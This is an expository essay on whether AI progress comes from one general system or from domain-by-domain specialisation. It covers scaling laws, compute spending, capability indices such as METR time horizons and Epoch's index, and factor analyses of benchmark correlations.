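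AlphaFold, the best-known specialised system in science, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, and designed it to use comparisons between related proteins. A later version also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, so AlphaFold has become broader, but only within molecular biology. Models that forecast the weather from decades of past observations are similarly specialised.

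These fields have a lot of data that is not text. A language model trained on every biology paper would learn a lot about proteins but get little practice at predicting their shapes. Sutton's lesson applies only in part to AlphaFold, because its designers used their knowledge of proteins as well as learning from data. General models can be useful in biology without replacing AlphaFold, because they can run it as a tool. But somebody still had to pay for AlphaFold and for the experiments that produced its training data, and improving a chatbot would not have supplied those experiments.

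### The argument from limited capacity

AlphaFold is the main example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. The paper argues that researchers should give up the goal of artificial general intelligence, partly because human intelligence is not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is bad at chess by a computer's standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

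Their case for specialised AI is similar. A system has finite energy and computing power, so the more tasks it handles, the less each one gets. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, where the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

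The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to, because it treats all conceivable problems alike, including those with no pattern to learn. The jobs that people want done are a small selection with a lot in common. A tax adviser and a contract lawyer both read long documents and look for exceptions, so a model can use some of the same capacity for both. Protein folding and laundry make a good example because they have much less in common than most pairs of office jobs. Negative transfer is a more serious objection, but its effect on performance has to be measured in controlled experiments and can't be derived from the theorem.

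Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for systems that specialise internally, for example by sending different inputs to different groups of weights. Many large models already do this. The larger of the two NVIDIA models has 550 billion weights but uses only 55 billion at a time. A company can therefore get some of the benefits of specialisation while training and selling a single model.

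Their alternative goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at other useful tasks. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This goal is close to the idea of a general system, but the two differ on whether learning should produce one system or many, and perhaps on how much each new task would cost. If adapting to a new task took an afternoon, the difference would hardly matter to a customer.

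### The argument from cost

Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton (2026) make an economic case for specialised models in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They point out that a company trains a model once but pays for electricity every time somebody uses it, and that models which reason at length have made each use far more expensive. They propose many small models, each with "domain-specific superintelligence", and a general model that splits each request among the right specialists. A question about a new drug might go to one model for law and another for biochemistry. Only those models would run, so the energy needed could be orders of magnitude lower, and some of the models could run on a phone.

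They do not expect ordinary text to be enough for this. They plan to write down the structure of each field explicitly, for example as a network of medical facts and the relations between them, and generate training exercises from it. QUEEN and the smaller NVIDIA model support the idea that a small model can do very well in a narrow field, but those two had reliable answers to learn from, provided by chess programs and software tests. For law or medicine, somebody would have to build the network of facts and keep it up to date, which is fairly traditional domain-by-domain spending. The general model in front would also have to detect when a legal problem changes the right answer in biochemistry.

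The usual answer to the cost argument is that a general model spreads its fixed cost over many uses. Suppose it costs *F* to build and serves *n* domains, while a specialist costs *f* to build for one domain. Each domain has *q* requests, which cost *g* each on the general model and *s* each on the specialist. The general model is cheaper if

*F*/*n* + *qg* < *f* + *qs*.

As a hypothetical example, a general model that cost $1 billion and served 1,000 domains would cost $1 million per domain. A specialist that cost $5 million to build and saved one cent per request would be cheaper only in a domain with more than 400 million requests. Specialists would then make sense for a few heavily used services, and the general model would serve the rest.

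In practice the two costs are linked, because developers can turn an existing general model into a specialist. If the adaptation cost $100,000 and the specialist still saved a cent per request, it would recover that cost after 10 million requests. Cheap general models could therefore lead to more specialists, which fits the mixed picture, in which one large purchase is followed by many small ones.

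The calculation assumes that both systems do the job equally well. If they don't, cost may hardly matter. A company developing a drug would rather have an accurate protein structure from AlphaFold than a cheaper guess from a language model, and it may need structures for only a few hundred proteins.

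## How closely have capabilities followed spending on compute?

The simplest account of AI progress is that models get better because companies buy more computing power. This fits the general-system view if the gains come from broad training, and the domain-by-domain view if they come from training on chosen tasks.

### Scaling laws

Developers track pretraining by measuring how wrong the model's predictions are. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of nine tenths gives 0.11. The average error over a large body of text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower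 loss means better predictions.

A scaling law relates the loss to the compute used in training. In its simplest form it is

*L* = *E* + *kC*^(−*a*).

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can be certain that the next word is "chocolate" and not "cheese". The loss above *E* is called the reducible loss. The constant *k* depends on the units, the data and the model's design, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the loss falls towards *E* as compute grows.

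If *a* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent. Halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million, so progress under this law is predictable but very expensive.

In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both then working with OpenAI, published the best-known early scaling laws for language models. They found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute and concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that models built this way were trained on too little data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four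 times as many weights and was trained on much less text.

The DeepMind team wrote the loss as *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *E* is the irreducible loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer divides it between the two in the best way, the reducible loss follows the simple power law with exponent *a* = αβ/(α + β). With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, *a* is about 0.15, so ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 30 per cent. The exponent in the 2020 formula is smaller partly because that formula had no *E* and treated the whole loss as reducible.

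Both papers are old, and each describes what happens when a developer scales up one training recipe. A company that finds better data or a better design changes the relationship between compute and performance.

### From loss to ability

Differences in loss between successive models look tiny. On OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.90 and GPT-4.5, a much larger model, about 0.876. These losses mean that GPT-4o gave the typical next token a probability of about 41 per cent and GPT-4.5 gave it about 42 per cent.

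Such a small change can matter partly because the loss is an average over easy and hard tokens. In a worked solution to a physics problem, most tokens are ordinary grammar and repeated symbols, which even a weak model predicts well. A few, such as the choice of equation or the sign of a term, determine whether the answer is right. An improvement that mainly affects those few tokens barely changes the average.

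Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.5 per cent per step, the figure is 61 per cent. Real agents can correct their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain how a model can go from useless to useful at a job without a dramatic change in its predictions.

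OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team gave a more theoretical explanation, which the software company Weights & Biases summarizes. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and a model can only compress text it has never seen if it has found some of the structure behind it. A slightly lower loss may therefore reflect a better general grasp of how things work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. This is close to the view that AI progress comes from one general system, at least for how the intelligence first arises.

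Still, a scaling law predicts a model's loss, not what the model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A very capable model could even have an infinite loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine such a model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give every word with a Z a probability of zero.

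### What companies spend

For about a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year. The computation a dollar buys rose by only about a third a year as chips improved, so most of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

Besides training runs, AI companies pay for the compute researchers use to try out ideas, most of which never end up in a released model. One projection put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $19 billion for 2026. Capital spending across the industry is much larger. In February 2026 Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company Alphabet planned to invest between $175 billion and $185 billion. These totals are a poor measure of the amount of training because they include land, buildings and chips that will serve customers for years, and in Amazon's case some warehouses.

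At least one leading company has used much less compute per model than outsiders assumed. In December 2026 McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these Claude models used less than five times as much compute. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, a leading model in early 2026 would have used more than a hundred times as much as GPT-4.

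A reply in the same thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and the figures cover only one company. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that one can judge a model's ability by the size of its training run. McCandlish similarly said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect because many recent gains came from better algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He still called compute an important foundation for the research.

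### Two ways to measure ability

To compare ability with compute over several years, researchers need a measure that does not run out. Most benchmarks do, because within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale to get around this. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark, which one can write as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))),

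where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise around that level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. If the same group of models does well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and overlaps of this kind let Epoch AI place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they share no tests. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires results on at least four benchmarks for each model.

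The index can overrate a model trained towards its benchmarks, and it can give a low score to a highly specialised model that is excellent in its own field. A single score also makes sense only if there is a single ability to measure, which correlations between benchmarks can help to test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the horizon from the model's results on them. In January 2026 it revised the set and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the earlier set had few tasks hard enough for the best models (METR, 2026).

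METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both began rising faster at around the same time. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2025, they doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months and 14 points a year means one every four months, which is close to METR's figures. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures rely on tests that are easy to score and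 both give software a prominent place.

If training compute had grown 4.5-fold a year throughout, the time horizon would have risen roughly as *C*^0.8 under the old trend and *C*^1.6 under the new one, so the same increase in compute would have produced about twice as many doublings of the time horizon. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that training runs may have grown more slowly than that in 2026, which would make the difference even larger. These trends give no stable rule for forecasting time horizons from training compute alone.

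### Why the pace changed in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that in the same few months developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users spent more inference compute on each problem. Higher spending on inference may explain much of the improvement. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. A chart of scores against training compute doesn't include the cost of running the models.

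The losses OpenAI published make it possible to separate pretraining from what came afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares them with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
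| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. By Epoch AI's old conversion, that is more than four doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that the loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

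This weakens the link between pretraining and ability more than the link between compute and ability, since reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. But pretraining covers almost everything people write about, while reinforcement learning needs specific tasks and graders. When reinforcement learning produces most of the gains, it becomes important to know which tasks the company chose.

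Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, continued along a straight line. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, the gains depended on what the models had been trained to do, even within programming. But a single benchmark could easily be an exception for other reasons.

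The timing also differed between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. The writer suspects that both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic got it later. Both companies were spending heavily throughout, so when each learned to use the method seems to have mattered more than how fast its budget grew.

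### Hardware, algorithms and data

If more compute explains only part of the progress, the rest must come from using compute better. Researchers usually express such gains as a multiplier, so a new method that gets the same result with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain in efficiency.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to divide these gains between models and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using many combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years,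 or a little less than a doubling each year.

The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers train a separate program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. The newer data is a general improvement in that it helps on many benchmarks at once, but the people who choose the pages also choose what the model will be good at. A filter that favours textbooks over football reports makes a model look more intelligent on a science test, and some of the 12-fold gain may come from this kind of filtering.

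Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, about a ten-millionth of 10^26, and warn that the balance may differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb almost any text. They also think the multiplier understates the value of work on model design, because much of that work made it possible to use more compute by preventing failures that occur only in very large runs.

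Any exact split of progress between compute and algorithms is also doubtful, because many algorithmic improvements do little in small runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a technique gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If a company adopted it while scaling up, the gain would come from both the algorithm and the compute, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. For the same reason, no fixed percentage of the total can be assigned to hardware. Better chips helped directly, by making computation cheaper, and indirectly, by making previously useless techniques worthwhile.

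Companies also need compute to develop better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company that doubled its research compute with the same staff would progress 37 per cent faster. METR had attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to make use of that help, and that counting the expansion reduces AI's share to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that algorithmic progress depends partly on the compute used for experiments, including the thousands that fail.

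Efficiency can greatly change how much capability a given sum buys, so ranking companies by spending can miss a strong competitor. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training run cost about $500,000 and used around half the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020. A Magic model trained with ten times as much compute as that run, for about $4 million, predicted text better than every publicly available open base model.

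### The acceleration of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI's models improved more on this measure in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

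The scaling law shows how strange this would be if compute were the only cause. Differentiating it gives

d*L*/d*t* = −*a*(*L* − *E*) × d(ln *C*)/d*t*,

so the loss falls in proportion to the growth rate of the logarithm of compute. With the same recipe, a sevenfold faster fall needs that growth rate to rise at least sevenfold, and slightly more as the reducible loss shrinks. If pretraining compute had been doubling each year, it would have to start growing 128-fold a year. If it had been growing 4.5-fold, it would have to grow about 37,000-fold, which no company could pay for. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute had hardly been growing before 2026, or its methods and data improved a great deal that year, or both.

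The earlier period was probably unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks this slow period explains the jump. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it previously couldn't. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research.

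If gw is right, AI doing the research contributed little to the acceleration, which is partly catching up and so may not last. OpenAI's results would also have come about two years after its spending. gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it. OpenAI's chart gives dates but not training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. Without it, nobody outside the company can measure how much of the fall came from scale.

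Part of the change could also come from OpenAI's method of measurement. OpenAI used a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens cannot explain a break in 2026. It does affect the average error per token, but OpenAI made that change in 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which matters more for deciding between the two pictures. A company that trained on more or better code would lower this loss faster than its loss on medical or legal text. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include as a typical part of pretraining. So the steepest improvement on record in a supposedly general process might partly be an improvement in coding, the domain where OpenAI has the most to gain.

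Broader measures did not show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on December 5. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts the next token better does not necessarily gain as much from reasoning at length. This is still a hypothesis, and it is also possible that the indices respond late or that better prediction of OpenAI's code helps less elsewhere than the loss suggests.

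### What the money pays for

Spending on compute alone has not determined how fast capabilities improve. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for three years while its budget grew, the largest gains of that period came from a new kind of training, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs far smaller than outsiders had assumed. Still, companies need compute for the experiments that find better methods and for the large runs that use them, and a company without much of it would struggle to stay at the frontier for long.

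Pretraining provides the best evidence in this record for the view that progress comes from one general system. One run on broad text improves a model in many domains without anyone choosing them in advance. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger model than GPT-4o, and it scored ten points higher. This was a gain from scale across a wide range of tests, although GPT-4.5 cost a great deal and o3 soon scored higher.

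Total spending is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's $19 billion for research compute would cover broad pretraining, reinforcement learning on code, practice on copies of websites, and experiments for single-purpose products. The accounts list all of this as compute, so if scores on office tasks rise with total spending, the cause could be a more capable general model or a larger budget for practising office tasks. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the share of compute used for chosen tasks could grow without any increase in pretraining.

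OpenAI has measured the losses of 13 models, but only on code. In a few days, it could measure the same models' losses on hospital notes, court judgments and engineering reports. That would settle part of the question by showing whether prediction improved everywhere in early 2026 or mainly in software.

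## Do abilities rise together because of one underlying ability?

OpenAI measured the losses it published in November 2026 only on its own code, but researchers have tested hundreds of models on mathematics, science, programming and office work. Models that do well in one of these domains usually do well in the others. This could be because all the scores depend on one underlying ability, as in the general-system picture, but the scores would also rise together if companies paid to improve every domain at once.

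### How closely the scores agree

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose five models take a maths test and a coding test. If they finish in the same order on both, the rank correlation is 1. If the order is reversed, it is −1, and if the two orders are unrelated, it is about 0.

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 15) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

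Principal component analysis adds up each model's test scores, weighting the tests so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. This total is the first component. Its share of the variance is the proportion of the differences in scores that can be reproduced from the total alone. The second component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences. In a school, the first component might be a pupil's overall marks, and the second might separate pupils who are better at science from those who are better at languages. Factor analysis is a related method designed to exclude the errors and quirks of each test. When one component or factor dominates, researchers call it a general factor.

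The size of the first component mostly restates the correlations. If there are *k* tests, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component explains 73 per cent of the variance in their scores. With no correlation, it would explain 10 per cent. A large first component therefore confirms that the scores rise together, but it is not separate evidence of a single cause.

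Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks with the most influence on it all had positive weights of similar size. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates from similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

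### What is left over is mostly Claude

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The author named it "Claudiness" because a colleague looked at the results and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

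This component was barely larger than one would expect in random data, but there is other evidence for the same pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's benchmark scores from a single capability number. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage had lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in maths may be shrinking, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

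These comparisons show which domains a company's models are relatively strong in, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster at software than at maths. This is because the method scales every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

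Suppose a company releases four models and tests them on maths, coding and law. In the deep world, each model has a general ability *g*, and its scores are 15*g* in maths, 10 + 15*g* in coding and 20 + 10*g* in law. In the contingent world, a model starts with scores of 0 in maths, 10 in coding and 20 in law. Each $10 million spent on practice in one subject raises the model's score in that subject alone, by 15 points in maths or coding and by 10 points in law. The company always spends the same amount on each subject.

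| Model | *g* in the deep world | Total spent on each subject in the contingent world | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 million | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 2 | $20 million | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 3 | $30 million | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 4 | $40 million | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Both worlds produce exactly these scores, so no analysis of the scores alone could tell the worlds apart. In both, every correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance.

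The two worlds would produce different results if the company changed its spending. Suppose it spends another $10 million each on maths and coding for a fifth model, but nothing more on law. In the contingent world, the new model scores 75 in maths, 85 in coding and still 60 in law. In the deep world, if the work raises *g* to 5, the law score rises to 70. Researchers could look for cases like this in records of what several companies spent on each subject, but companies rarely publish such figures. Controlled training experiments are a more direct test.

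As another test, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training. The search would also tend to find benchmarks that make AI look uneven, because those on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

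Claudiness is some evidence against the purest form of the deep world, where a company could not make its models lean towards particular abilities. Epoch AI considers it weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. But data bought for one domain might also help in others. Epoch AI also points out that progress could remain broad in the contingent world as long as developers can pay for improvements in every domain.

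Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was the reason. The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human scores. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that scores would correlate because the tests share some of those abilities.

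Thomson's idea falls between Epoch AI's two worlds and would fit the mixed picture. Reviewing a contract and fixing a program both require a model to read long instructions, keep track of names and check its own work. Training on contracts might improve those shared skills, and so help the model a little with programs, without raising one ability that underlies all the others.

### Newer and larger models

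Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have both bigger feet and more words. Release dates can likewise make benchmark scores correlate. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a comparison that includes both will show strong correlations even between unrelated abilities.

Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. The data were 19 models' results on five tests of knowledge, maths, science and programming. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive. So newer models being better explains only part of the general factor in these data.

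Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment with 96 versions of recent models that had results on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this 14.9-point fall was wide, from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Some of the 96 versions were the same model with different reasoning settings. With only one version of each model, the first factor's share started at 90.2 per cent and fell by 24.1 points.

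Adjusting for date doesn't necessarily bring the figure closer to the truth. If AI improved between 2023 and 2026 because a single underlying ability rose, the adjustment would remove much of the evidence for it. The adjustment is more useful for the narrower question of whether the best model at maths in a given month also tends to be the best at law. Even if it does, the reason may be that its developer had more money to spend on both.

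Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor among open models mostly reflected their number of weights. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests in that study fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from size.

Kearns considers this a problem because the aim was to measure abilities such as reasoning, and the number of weights was already known. It is less of a problem for the general-system picture, because if a larger network does better at nearly everything, a company can improve many domains with one purchase. But the larger network may do better only because it can hold more of the separate things in its training data. Then it would not help with a domain missing from that data.

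### Shared training data and shared ancestors

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A larger or better collection can therefore raise scores in chemistry and law together without any transfer between them. Krakauer lists this as one reason correlations between abilities may not mean the same thing in models as in people.

Many models are also built from the same base model. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 open models on 56 subjects from a multiple-choice exam. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916, but about 98 per cent of the models were variants that users had made from a fairly small set of base models. A variant retains most of its base model's knowledge of history and physics, so testing a hundred variants of one model provides much less evidence than testing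 a hundred unrelated models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that this makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most popular model families. In their study of more than 4,000 open models, a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the models' answers well. Some abilities therefore seem to be shared across benchmarks and others specific to one, though the separate factors could partly reflect a benchmark's format or repetitive questions.

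### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's title comes from a comparison of four periods, using four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and short programming tasks.

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

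Krakauer argues that all abilities rose together until early 2024 because companies followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, and that companies then began to specialise, with more training on code, the use of tools and reasoning at length. This would fit the domain-by-domain picture, but the last row is too weak to support it. Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four tests are too few for a significance test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to see what chance would produce, the first component reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often.

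The better evidence is an analysis of the two middle periods that includes a fifth test, on graduate-level science. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The models came out within months of one another, so release dates had little effect. But each period had only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could change the result a lot. The tests were also getting easy for the best models. When most scores are close to the maximum, small errors can change the models' order, and the correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

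Krakauer also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, because after its removal 7 of the 10 correlations between the five tests became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this comes from the arithmetic of removing the factor. If you subtract a pupil's average mark from each of their marks, the remainders add up to zero, so any positive ones must be offset by negative ones. With five tests of nearly equal weight, this effect alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that getting better at maths made any model worse at programming.

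### The choice of tests

A general factor can reflect only the abilities that the tests measure. Even a wide range of tests needs enough models, because, as *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out, *n* models can differ in at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Most benchmarks also test things that developers want their models to be good at and that are easy to mark. A set that included chess, at which general models are still mediocre, would probably give a smaller general factor.

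*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the largest collection of public scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but it includes only 23 per cent of the possible results. Two components accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in the parts of the table with no gaps, but these parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks and only six models. Using the whole table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's remaining scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of about four points.

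The result is impressive, but such predictions would also work in the contingent world as long as companies kept dividing their money in the same way. The second component separated coding and long documents from competition maths and searching the web. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention earlier work that relates this component to how much a model had trained on the kind of task in each test. If that is right, part of what looks like a difference in ability comes from how much each model trained on similar tasks.

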